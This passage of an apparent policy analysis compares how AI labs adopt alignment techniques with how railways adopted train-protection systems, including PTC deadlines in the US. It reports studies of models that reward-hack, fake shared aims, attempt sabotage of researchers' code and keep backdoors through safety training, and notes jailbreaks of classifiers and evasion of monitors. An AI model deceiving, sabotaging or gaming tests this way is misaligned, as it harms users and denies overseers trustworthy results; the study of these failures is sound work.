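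The gain in protection is also less certain than the saving. Testers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's breach rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaches on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

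The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic in the background. The technique's refusal rate can vary between deployments. On Fable 5, where the safeguards cover far more of biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05%, because it is an upper limit and a session can contain many requests. But refusals depend heavily on what a lab decides to block, as the 85% fall in diverted biology requests that August shows. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has its own two-stage filter for biology, with a first stage that detects the topic instead of jailbreaks.

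### Inoculation prompting

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model tampers with its tests to earn the reward. Better tests would help, but they can be expensive or impossible to write. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the damage with little extra work. During training, the researchers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as code that passes the given tests but fails on everything else. When the instruction is removed after training, the model misbehaves less than one trained normally.

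The method may work because a model that is prompted to hack can do so by following instructions, so training does less to make it cheat unasked. In support of this explanation, prompts that more strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training worked better as inoculations. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings tested, without much loss of the skills the model was meant to learn.

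Anthropic tried the method in a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that left room for cheating, selected from Anthropic's real training.

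The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In tests, it cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it attempted sabotage about 12% of the time.

Safety training on human preferences, using the usual chat-style prompts, fixed only part of this. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests, so a lab that ran only those tests would have judged it safe. But the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a long job with tools such as a code editor.

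More varied safety training did work, and so did preventing the hacks. Inoculation, in which the training prompt presents hacks as acceptable, also worked. The model still used hacks on nearly every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The method added about one line of text, and Anthropic reported that it was already using it to train its production models.

The one-line estimate of the work involved may be slightly too low. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) presents evidence that models trained with inoculation prompts still misbehave under some system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The estimate leaves out the time spent testing for those prompts. It is also unclear how many labs use the method, since a line in a training prompt leaves nothing for outsiders to inspect.

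### Alignment pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) worked on the text a model learns from before it is trained as an assistant. Much writing about AI describes systems that deceive or rebel, and the researchers suspected that a model learns from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

Researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of invented documents, such as news stories and film plots. In one model's documents, AI systems faced with a hard choice behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly.

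The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The figures below show how often each model chose the bad option before any training as an assistant.

| Training text | Questions whose scenarios appeared in the invented documents | Other questions |
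|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most useful for a lab because adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to unfamiliar questions. It also persisted after the usual assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples.

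Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. The extra documents added about 1% to the time a model of this size needs anyway. The researchers also paid for other models to write almost 15 million documents. A lab would not need to restart training from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

The average score on seven capability tests fell by up to four percentage points. The researchers call this a minimal tax, but a frontier lab might disagree, since competing models can be only four points apart. Nobody knows whether the loss would be the same in a much larger model. It is also uncertain how well a choice between two written options predicts what a model does in a long agentic task.

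The team came from Geodesic Research, a small research group, along with two universities and the UK AI Security Institute. Outsiders like these can publish a method, but only a frontier lab can try it at full scale, and none has reported doing so. Labs disclose little about their pretraining text, so one could already be using the method.

### Text watermarking

Watermarking is a safety measure against people who pass off machine-written text as human. It is not an alignment technique, because it doesn't change how a model behaves or show whether the model is behaving well. It is relevant here because OpenAI reportedly had a working version and held it back after asking its users about it.

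A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. In one simple kind of watermark, a secret key marks half of the possible words as favoured at each step, and the software nudges the model towards them. Ordinary writing contains favoured words about half the time. If a text of n words contains a share p of them, anyone with the key can calculate

z = 2√n × (p − 0.5)

which measures how far the text is from what chance would produce. With 60% favoured words, a 400-word essay scores 4, and an unmarked essay would score that high about once in 30,000 times. A 50-word paragraph scores only 1.4, which unmarked text reaches about once in 13. Rewriting swaps favoured words for arbitrary ones and pulls p back towards one half. OpenAI's system may work differently, but any watermark of this general kind is weaker on short or edited text.

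The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's tool in August 2024. The tool had been ready for about a year by then, according to a summary by The Decoder (2024). Search Engine Journal reported that it was 99.9% effective according to internal documents, though OpenAI warned that people could defeat it by having another AI model reword the text.

OpenAI had also commissioned a survey in April 2023 (dated by Willison, 2024), in which people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. Its own users were less keen. The Decoder reports that a detector would put off nearly a third of them, while Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30% would use ChatGPT less. In the Journal's original wording, they would use it less if OpenAI added watermarks and a rival did not, so the survey measured the loss of use from going first. People also threaten to leave a service more often than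 they leave it, so the real loss would probably have been smaller.

Google began watermarking text from its Gemini app in 2024. Anthropic followed in August 2026, when EU legal duties to mark AI output took effect. It marks Claude's text everywhere, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Its announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, still describes the technology as early and significantly limited. textGrain marks text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU, and developers elsewhere can choose to turn it on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). OpenAI's tests showed that editing can weaken the mark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

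OpenAI's decision to limit the watermark to the region where rivals must have one too is consistent with both worry about losing users and sincere doubts about the technology, which it had also expressed.

### How long each technique took

| Technique | Published | First reported in production | Lag | Reported cost | Labs known to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | 2017 | January 2022, as OpenAI's default | About 4½ years | Under 2% of pretraining compute, plus contractors; some capability lost and mostly recovered | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
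| Constitutional classifiers, first version | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months | 23.7% more computing per answer; 0.38 points more refusals | Anthropic; OpenAI has a similar filter |
| Constitutional classifiers, cheaper version | January 2026 | December 2025, as a background trial | None | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of traffic refused | Anthropic |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025 | About a month | About one line of prompt | Anthropic |
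| Alignment pretraining | January 2026 | No report | Still running | About 1% more training text; up to 4 points of capability | None reported |
| Text watermarking | OpenAI's tool ready by about August 2023 | Google 2024, Anthropic August 2026, OpenAI October 2026 | About 3 years at OpenAI | Almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI |

The lags are less precise than they look because, while a railway's fitting date is on record, a lab decides when to publish a technique and when to disclose that it is using it. Anthropic could have used inoculation prompting for months before the first paper on it appeared, and it was already testing its cheaper classifiers before the paper on them came out. In these cases a short lag may mean fast adoption or late publication. The lag for human preferences was long because in 2017 no language model was good enough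 for anyone to want it as an assistant.

The cost column is incomplete too. None of the labs gives a figure for engineering time, although the *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. The labs also don't report how many customers they have lost because of a safeguard.

### Three explanations for leaving a technique unused

In October 2021 Redwood Research, an alignment research group in Berkeley, answered questions from the public on an internet forum. Buck Shlegeris, the group's chief technology officer, opened the session with *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Buck, 2021). He probably also wrote the answer discussed here, although colleagues were answering questions too.

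One proposed answer is that a lab will use a sufficiently reliable technique if the pressure to do so outweighs the inconvenience. The pressure might come from its leaders or its employees. The inconvenience might be unfamiliar software, a more complicated process, or work that the organisation is bad at.

A lab might leave a good alignment technique unused because it doesn't care, though that would be surprising if the technique were easy to use. It might care somewhat but find the technique too inconvenient. Or the technique might make the lab's model worse or more expensive than its competitors' models, in which case even strong pressure might not be enough to get the lab to adopt it.

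OpenAI's watermark best fits the last of these. It needed little computing and no change in how the company trained its models, so inconvenience probably doesn't explain why OpenAI left it unused for three years. The survey suggests that the obstacle was the risk of losing customers to a rival that didn't mark its text. That risk shrinks when every large provider has to mark its text, and OpenAI installed the watermark once a rule required this, in the region where the rule applied.

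The first constitutional classifiers don't fit this pattern as well. They increased the computing needed for each answer by almost a quarter, the largest such increase in the table, yet Anthropic had them in production within four months. It seems to have been under pressure to deploy them because of its own safety framework. It had also limited the classifiers to a narrow range of forbidden subjects, so they annoyed fewer customers.

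Human preferences expose a gap in the model. The 2021 answer gave dealing with human labellers as an example of something that machine-learning researchers find annoying and therefore avoid. About three months later OpenAI made a method built on human labelling its default. The inconvenience was real, but the product was so much better that it hardly mattered. A better rule would be that a lab adopts a technique when

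pressure + the lab's own gain > cost

Labs gained a lot from training on human preferences and almost nothing from watermarking. Classifiers benefit a lab mostly by protecting it from scandal and letting it release a strong model sooner.

None of the cases clearly shows that a lab did not care about safety. Alignment pretraining could have been the best test of this, since it is cheap and outsiders have published the method. But labs might be using it without saying so, or they might have tried it and disliked the loss of capability.

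### Does low cost explain fast uptake?

Inoculation prompting is nearly free and Anthropic adopted it almost immediately, as one would expect if cost determined adoption. The other techniques fit that explanation less well. The most expensive classifiers went into production quickly, while watermarking took years at OpenAI despite needing little computing. With so few techniques, and most of the figures from one company, even a consistent pattern would be weak evidence.

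The techniques in the table will also tend to be cheap, because it includes only those that somebody thought worth using or at least announcing. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may keep safety research to themselves because it would help competitors or attackers, or because writing papers is tedious. If Anthropic had tried a method that doubled the price of every answer and dropped it, the public might never have heard of it. Delaney and colleagues also judged costly methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, too early in their development to help with current products.

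Cost can also fall because a lab has adopted a technique. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from about 24% to 1% in a year. For much of that time it was running them on customer traffic, so it had a strong reason to reduce the overhead. The estimated cost of British ATP rose instead, partly because the scheme grew. It is much easier to reduce the cost of software after installation than the cost of equipment fitted to thousands of trains and signals. A lab that rejects a technique because the first version is too expensive may therefore be rejecting one that would have become affordable within a year of use.

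## Cheaper partial measures that take the place of full ones

When ministers turned down network-wide ATP in 1995, they backed work on a cheaper system, which became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). TPWS cut the risk from missed red signals so much that full ATP became much harder to justify, and Britain still relies on it in 2026. AI labs face a similar choice between cheap alignment techniques that work most of the time and expensive ones that might also work where the cheap ones fail.

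### How TPWS replaced ATP

TPWS was easier to fit because engineers built it on top of AWS, the older warning system, according to Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*. TPWS could use the space and wiring that trains already had for AWS. It also needs only a timer, whereas British Rail's ATP had to measure mechanically how far a train had travelled, which caused problems.

According to Riddington and colleagues, Railtrack estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by missed red signals, at about 20% of the cost of ATP. Informed Sources (2019), a column by the railway journalist Roger Ford, gives a similar estimate, that TPWS would prevent 70% of the deaths and injuries for 10–20% of the cost.

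The TPWS project slowed during privatisation, and by 1998 the system was much more complex and expensive than its designers had first proposed. By the time of the public inquiry into train protection, it was expected to cost over £450m, compared with British Rail's estimate of £759m for ATP. Railtrack's figure of 20% could still have been right only if the price of ATP had risen to more than £2bn.

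The government decided in 1998 to make TPWS compulsory, a year after a crash at Southall, west London, killed seven people. Ministers signed the regulations in summer 1999, with a deadline of 2004. That October, 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove, and Railtrack promised to finish a year early. The industry met the new date and, according to Informed Sources, kept to its budget.

### A stopgap with an end date

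Professor John Uff, who led the Southall inquiry, and Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, also ran a joint inquiry into train protection, which reported in 2001. It found that TPWS would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall. Uff and Cullen were also concerned that TPWS does not fail safe. If the equipment breaks, the brakes may not come on when they should, and the driver may get no warning.

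Some people urged the inquiry to abandon TPWS and bring forward ETCS, the European form of full ATP. Uff and Cullen concluded that cancelling TPWS would not bring ETCS any sooner, so they kept TPWS as a stopgap. *Signalling system evolution and historical context* gives ten years as the intended limit for this stopgap.

Passenger groups feared that the stopgap would last much longer. According to Dyer, they reasoned that after paying for TPWS, the companies would save most by not fitting ETCS until their signals and trains wore out, which could take 30 years. Uff and Cullen also did not trust the fragmented industry to act promptly on its own. They wanted regulations requiring ETCS on the East Coast and Great Western main lines by 2006, on all lines with trains running at over 100 mph by 2008, and on all those trains by 2010.

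The industry replied in April 2002 with a joint report, summarised by Riddington and colleagues. The industry argued that only level 2 of ETCS would suit the British network, because level 1 would limit the number of trains. It also claimed that the inquiry's timetable would cause more deaths by pushing passengers onto the roads. It estimated that, with TPWS already in place, the accelerated scheme would cost £75m per life saved. The government accepted the case for waiting.

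The Health and Safety Commission closed most of the inquiry's recommendations between 2002 and 2005. It closed those on ETCS on the basis of the industry's plans at the time. Pam Warren, a survivor of Ladbroke Grove, later reviewed the recommendations and questioned whether four of the ETCS ones had been met. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR, 2021) replied that they had, explaining that TPWS had reduced the risk so much that fitting ETCS purely for train protection "was not reasonably practicable".

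Some ETCS has been installed for other reasons. In 2018, trains on the central London section of the Thameslink line began to run automatically under ETCS protection, which helps the busy line carry more trains. ORR thinks the best opportunity to install ETCS on the rest of the network is when old signals wear out and need replacing, but in 2021 the industry had yet to establish a plan for this. *Signalling system evolution and historical context* still describes ATP on all main-line routes as a plan and expects TPWS to last "for many more years to come".

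### The record since 2003

In 1999, drivers passed 2.67 red signals per million train miles. Ten years later the rate was 0.66, a fall of 75%, according to Informed Sources. The estimated risk from these incidents fell further, to 12.8% of its 2001 level. TPWS was not the only cause, because the industry also fitted a device that reminds drivers not to set off against a red signal.

In *The safest railway yet*, Evans used figures for 2013/14 to estimate the remaining risk. The industry's model predicted 0.55 deaths a year from collisions after missed red signals. A fatal train accident kills about four people on average, so this meant roughly one fatal accident every seven years. None had happened since the industry finished fitting TPWS.

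Serious accidents have happened since. At Salisbury in 2021, a train passed a red signal and hit another, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reported that 14 people needed hospital treatment. In October 2024, a passenger died when two trains collided head-on at Talerddig in Wales. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) attributes the crash to one train running past its authorised stopping point on slippery rails. Talerddig is weak evidence about TPWS, because any system that works through the brakes may fail when the wheels slide.

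The collision at Elstow, near Bedford, on 19 June 2026 is more relevant. A train from Corby ran into the back of a stationary train, killing the Corby train's driver, Shaun Burton, and injuring more than 160 people. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026) reports that the train in front had stopped because a fault in its AWS had applied the brakes. *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* (White, 2026) reports that the Corby train passed the red signal behind the stationary train at 58 mph and then accelerated. Its brakes came on only about ten seconds before the impact, and RAIB is still investigating why.

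The drivers' union, Aslef, says this stretch of line did not have TPWS and that TPWS would have prevented the crash (Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train*). The regulations require TPWS mainly at junctions and other places where a missed signal is especially dangerous. If the union is right, the crash happened in a gap in protection that the railway accepted when it chose a partial system. Full ATP would have monitored the train all the way to the signal.

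One such accident does not show that the estimate of the remaining risk was too low. At one fatal accident every seven years, Britain could have expected about three between 2003 and 2026, and even Elstow and Talerddig together make only two. The death toll is less reassuring, because it could easily have been much higher. About 257 people were on the two trains at Elstow, which Railnews says collided at 49 mph.

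### Why a partial measure makes the full one look worse

Suppose a full protection system costs £100m and would prevent £150m of harm from accidents. Its benefit-cost ratio is 1.5, so it is worth buying. A partial system costs £20m and prevents 65% of the harm, or £97.5m. Once the partial system is in place, only £52.5m of harm remains for the full one to prevent. The full system still costs £100m, so its ratio falls to about 0.5.

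In general, if the full system costs C, the total harm is H and the partial system removes a share s of it, the ratio for the full system falls from

H / C to (1 − s) × H / C

The same calculation explains part of the 2002 report's figure of £75m per life saved. British Rail's ATP would have cost about £14m per death prevented. If TPWS had already prevented 65% of those deaths, the same equipment would have cost £14m / 0.35, or £40m, for each remaining death it prevented. The rest of the increase presumably came from the cost of ETCS itself and from the accelerated timetable.

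By 2015 there was even less to gain. According to Informed Sources, an industry group calculated that the railway could reasonably spend about £2.4m a year, or £40m over 25 years after discounting, to deal with all the remaining risk from missed red signals. That might pay for a better version of TPWS, but it is about a twentieth of what British Rail had expected ATP to cost two decades earlier.

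In the example, buying the partial system and stopping there is still the best choice available. It leaves society £77.5m better off, while buying the full system at the start would have produced a gain of only £50m.

Buying the partial system first sometimes leads to a worse result. If the total harm is £250m, buying the full system at the start would have gained slightly more, £150m against £142.5m. But once the partial system has been installed, the remaining £87.5m of harm no longer justifies spending £100m on the full system. The loss is small, though, and can never exceed the £20m price of the partial system, because the owner could still buy the full one and would have wasted only that amount.

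### When the remaining risk is hard to see

A cheap first step can do much more damage if it leads people to underestimate the harm that remains. Suppose the true harm in the example is £400m, but past accidents suggest £150m because the worst kind of accident has not happened yet. The partial system leaves £140m of harm, enough to justify the full system, but the owner believes only £52.5m is left and so does not buy the full system.

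A partial system can make this mistake more likely by preventing the common accidents and leaving the severe ones. If the 35% of accidents that TPWS misses were on average twice as harmful as those it prevents, TPWS would reduce accidents by 65% but harm by only 48%.

Uff and Cullen had some reason to worry about this. Basic TPWS may not stop fast trains in time, and Dyer notes that about a third of British route mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph, at which a collision is likely to be worse. The later TPWS+ reduced this risk at some locations.

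Still, Britain's decision to delay ETCS looks mostly sensible, because railways can observe the remaining risk fairly well. Drivers passed 293 red signals in 2013/14, nearly all without a serious accident. With that many incidents, analysts can estimate how often a train reaches a point where it could hit another, and at what speed, without waiting for a disaster. Evans thinks even upgrades to TPWS should be made only if their benefits justify their costs. He also quotes RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, as accepting that spending on European signalling was "far in excess" of its safety value.

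A partial measure is more likely to take the place of a full one when failures produce few near misses, or when the people in charge cannot recognise them.

### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for failures that cheap alignment techniques have in common. They took seven techniques and considered which of seven conditions might cause each of them to fail. One condition is that developers refuse to pay the alignment tax. The other six are about the technique itself:

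- models become extremely capable, or improve in a sudden jump;
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims;
- AI systems that are supposed to check each other collude;
- training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- a model behaves well in training but not in unfamiliar situations.

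The table shows how many of these six conditions might defeat each technique. A range means Dung and Mai are unsure, or that their discussion and summary table differ.

| Technique | How it works | Alignment tax | Conditions that might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's preferences supply the reward | Low | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model judges answers against written rules | Low | 6 |
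| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | Low | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a judge | Uncertain | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Low to moderate | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AI assistants, and a new model learns from the results | High | 1–3 |
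| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | High | 0–2 |

The first three techniques share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai say this is because all three rely on the usual way of building a model, which is to pretrain it and then adjust its behaviour. That reliance also makes them cheap. TPWS was likewise quick to fit because it used AWS equipment, but it inherited that equipment's unreliability.

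Representation engineering is an exception to the pattern, because it is fairly cheap and has few weaknesses. But it may fail against a model that learned early to deceive, or it may teach a model to deceive more skilfully. These failures are among the hardest to detect by testing, so counting weaknesses probably makes the technique look better than it is. The analysis is exploratory and rests on the judgement of two researchers, who did not test the techniques. It is stronger evidence that the cheap techniques share weaknesses than that any technique has exactly two or five.

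### Debate, amplification and Scientist AI

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, such as which of two computer programs is safer. Each can attack the other's argument over several rounds. A human judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Proponents hope that lying is harder than telling the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws. The judge then only has to follow the disputed point instead of checking all the work.

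Mathematical results support this under idealised assumptions, even when the honest side faces a much stronger opponent. Real judges are more limited, and Dung and Mai compare a person judging a debate between superintelligent systems to a gorilla judging a debate between people. Debate is also expensive if every training example needs several rounds and a human verdict, though a model trained to imitate the judges could give most of the verdicts.

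Iterated amplification starts with a person who has a task too hard to do alone. The person breaks it into easier parts, gives those to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly. That model becomes the assistant for the next round, so the person can take on harder tasks. In theory, every ability the model gains comes from work that a person has supervised. But somebody has to break down every training task, and some may be too complicated for anyone to break down.

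Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. One part would form theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. The system would not make plans or act on them, so it should have no reason to deceive anyone or seek power. It could still check the actions of an ordinary AI agent. Dung and Mai expect models built this way to be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. They also think a very capable system might still develop goals.

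As of October 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with either debate or amplification. A lab could be experimenting with them privately, but there is no public sign that either has become part of normal training the way human feedback has.

### Have cheap techniques made the expensive ones look unnecessary?

Cheap techniques could reduce labs' interest in expensive ones, as TPWS reduced interest in ETCS. Training on human feedback already makes models polite and helpful in most conversations, so a lab considering amplification would expect a high cost and little improvement in everyday use.

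Switching methods may also become less attractive over time. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering all fit into the usual way of building models, so a lab can combine them. In debate and amplification, as their inventors describe them, a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour together, and Scientist AI needs a different kind of training altogether. As ordinary models improve, a lab would give up more by starting again with another method.

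Labs may be right to stay with the cheap techniques, because the remaining risk could be small. But that risk is much harder to estimate than on a railway, where a train that passes a red signal leaves a record. A model that pretends to share its developers' aims would try to pass their tests, so good results might mean that it is safe or that it is good at pretending. Anthropic's reward-hacking model was a milder case. After its first safety training, it behaved well only in chat-style tests.

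### Are several imperfect layers enough?

The usual reply is that no single technique has to be perfect. Engineers protect nuclear plants with several safeguards, so an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe parts of their safety work this way. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times.

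That figure assumes that the failures are independent. If all ten techniques failed in the same cases, ten would be no better than one. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but even a small overlap matters a great deal. If each technique fails 10% of the time, but a shared condition such as a deceptive model defeats all ten in 1% of cases, the combined failure rate is at least 1%.

| Number of techniques | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared condition |
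|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

Adding more techniques of the same kind after the third achieves almost nothing. A lab would do better to look for one that works under the condition that makes the others all fail, even if it is less reliable in general.

There is some experimental evidence that the failures of different safety techniques overlap. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of models with a backdoor, which makes them misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Training with human feedback, on examples of good answers and against deliberate attacks could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

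Railways have had trouble with overlapping layers too. TPWS depends on parts of AWS, so one fault could disable both. After the Elstow crash, the transport union TSSA complained in its *Response to RAIB interim report on Bedford rail crash* that "multiple layers of safety protection" had failed to prevent it. But investigators have not yet established which layers were present and working.

The case for layering safety techniques is stronger when they work in different ways. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering because, by their count, the only weakness the two share is that a model may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Nobody knows yet whether the combination works in practice. Dung and Mai left monitoring and safety tests out of their analysis but consider them promising additional layers. For example, a classifier that blocks dangerous answers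 does not depend on the main model being aligned, although a sufficiently capable model might learn to evade it.

Labs could also develop an expensive technique without using it straight away. If models began to resist being shut down, for instance, a lab with another training method ready could switch to it. Dung and Mai doubt that private labs will pay for Scientist AI or amplification while the labs fear falling behind, so they suggest that governments fund the work.

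## Why legal deadlines were missed

A government can require companies to adopt a safety system they would not buy voluntarily. The United States did this with positive train control (PTC), even though its estimated safety benefits were only about a twentieth of its cost. The railroads installed it five years after the deadline Congress had set.

### Twelve years to meet a seven-year deadline

President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October 2008, five weeks after the Chatsworth crash. Railroads had until 31 December 2015 to put PTC into operation on main lines with regular passenger trains, and on busy freight lines that carried poisonous-to-inhale chemicals such as chlorine. Each railroad also had to send the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) a plan within 18 months, and all of them did.

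In August 2012 the FRA warned Congress that the railroads were unlikely to finish on time. That year the Senate approved a bill to allow one-year extensions up to 2018, and a House committee approved another to move the deadline to 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final transport law included neither change.

On 29 October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018. It allowed up to two more years for any railroad that had by then installed all its equipment, acquired its radio frequencies and agreed a new schedule with the FRA. By June 2018, PTC was running on 66% of the freight route miles that needed it, but on almost none of the passenger network. The railroads finished in December 2020, at the end of the extra time. The FRA had estimated the total cost at about $14 billion.

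### What held the railroads up

The fullest account of the delay is *Positive Train Control* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO interviewed the four largest freight railroads, 12 smaller ones and 13 commuter railroads. Twenty of the 29 expected to finish one to five years late, and three could give no date. Five expected to finish their own tracks on time, and one had an exemption.

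| Problem that was delaying PTC or might delay it | Railroads that named it |
|---|---|
| Making the components work together, and testing them | 22 of 29 |
| Developing the components | 21 of 29 |
| The FRA's limited resources | 21 of 29 |
| Making different railroads' systems compatible | 19 of 29 |
| Waiting for a large freight railroad or Amtrak | 16 of 29 |
| Approval of radio poles | 8 of 29 |
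| Radio frequencies | 7 of 29 |
| Money | 5 of 13 commuter railroads, about half of the smaller freight railroads installing PTC, none of the 4 largest |

Late railroads have an obvious reason to blame somebody else, but officials at other agencies confirmed several of these problems.

The most basic reason was that nobody could buy a finished PTC system in 2008. PTC needs more than 20 major components. Some existed in an earlier form, but no manufacturer had designed or tested them to work together as a PTC system. The largest freight railroads chose a common system in which each locomotive finds its position by satellite and receives its instructions by radio. This system depends on a central server that collects data from a railroad's crew, locomotive and dispatching computers, which are different at every company. The railroads had expected the final version of the server in 2014, but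 it was still in testing in September 2015.

A system with many new parts is likely to be late even if each part is likely to be ready on time. If each of 20 parts has an independent 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all of them will be is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Testing took longer than planned because a change to one component could require retesting others. Railroads suspended trials on trains in regular service after laboratory tests found two serious faults in the onboard software. Some railroads tried to save time by installing equipment before its software was finished, and one small railroad then found thousands of defects.

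Few companies could supply the parts. Two made the central servers, two made the onboard computers and three made the trackside equipment. Smaller railroads complained that these suppliers put the largest customers first. One small railroad could not get its calls returned until a large freight railroad intervened. A commuter railroad reported that some of its costs had tripled.

Railroads had two problems with radio. The seven largest freight railroads had formed a company to buy the frequencies they needed, but in April 2015 more than half of the commuter railroads still had none. The freight railroads had also put up about 10,000 radio poles without the reviews that federal law requires to protect the environment, historic places and tribal sites. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission asked them to stop. The commission and the railroads agreed on a faster review process the following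 year, but railroads told GAO that they had lost at least a year. FRA officials said they had not anticipated the problem.

PTC needs equipment on both the track and the train, and American railroads often run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's delay can hold up another. By May 2015, one large freight railroad had decided that four of the 260 companies using its tracks needed PTC, and it was still assessing others. Some small railroads were waiting for such decisions before starting work.

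Money was mainly a problem for commuter and small freight railroads. Some commuter railroads thought repairing bridges should come first. One small freight railroad expected PTC to cost $32 million, as much as ten years of its other capital projects combined. Three of the four commuter railroads that expected to finish on time had received state or federal money. By 2018 the federal government had provided about $2 billion in loans and grants, mostly for commuter lines.

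The FRA had 13 people to give technical support to the 40 railroads covered by the law. It also had to certify each railroad's safety plan, which could run to more than 5,000 pages, and it took about seven months to review the first. Its rules allowed 180 days for each review, so a railroad had to submit its plan by about 4 July 2015 to be sure of an answer by the deadline. By late July only two had done so. Officials said there was no backlog, so the shortage of reviewers was more a risk for later plans than a cause of the delay so far.

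The FRA also knew too little about how late each railroad was. Officials admitted that the railroads' annual reports were not detailed enough to track progress. The implementation plans from 2010 were out of date, and the law made them awkward to correct. When railroads asked in 2012 whether they could submit plans that ran past 2015, the FRA replied that it could approve them only on condition that Congress changed the deadline. By September 2015, none of the railroads had updated its plan to show a later date.

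### How the railroads got the date moved

As the deadline approached, several of the largest railroads, including BNSF and Union Pacific, told Congress they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on lines without PTC. Cities use chlorine, one of those chemicals, to purify drinking water, and many commuter trains run on freight railroads' tracks.

The railroads had their own reasons to avoid running trains illegally. The FRA could fine them (for example, $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track), and some told GAO they feared greater liability for an accident after the deadline. But a shutdown would have hurt the public quickly and visibly, and Congress could prevent it by extending the deadline.

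A deadline that nearly everybody misses is hard to enforce. If only one large railroad had been late, the FRA could have fined it or restricted its trains while the others carried on. With most of the industry late, the same measures would have disrupted rail traffic across the country. Each railroad's risk of serious punishment therefore fell as the others got further behind.

Of the 29 railroads, 27 wanted an extension. The four largest freight railroads all wanted a single new date for the whole industry. One of them, along with the industry's trade association, argued that separate dates would put the first railroad to finish at a disadvantage, because faults in its new system might reduce the traffic it could carry. Since 2013, GAO had recommended letting the FRA grant extensions case by case, which would have suited railroads in different circumstances and spread out the FRA's work.

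Congress gave every railroad three more years, but made any further extension depend on conditions that the FRA could check. The FRA also began to require monthly progress reports from each railroad, and in November 2015 it published a plan for enforcing the new deadline, as GAO later recorded. After that, it could see long before the final deadline which railroads were falling behind.

### Impossible, or just convenient to miss?

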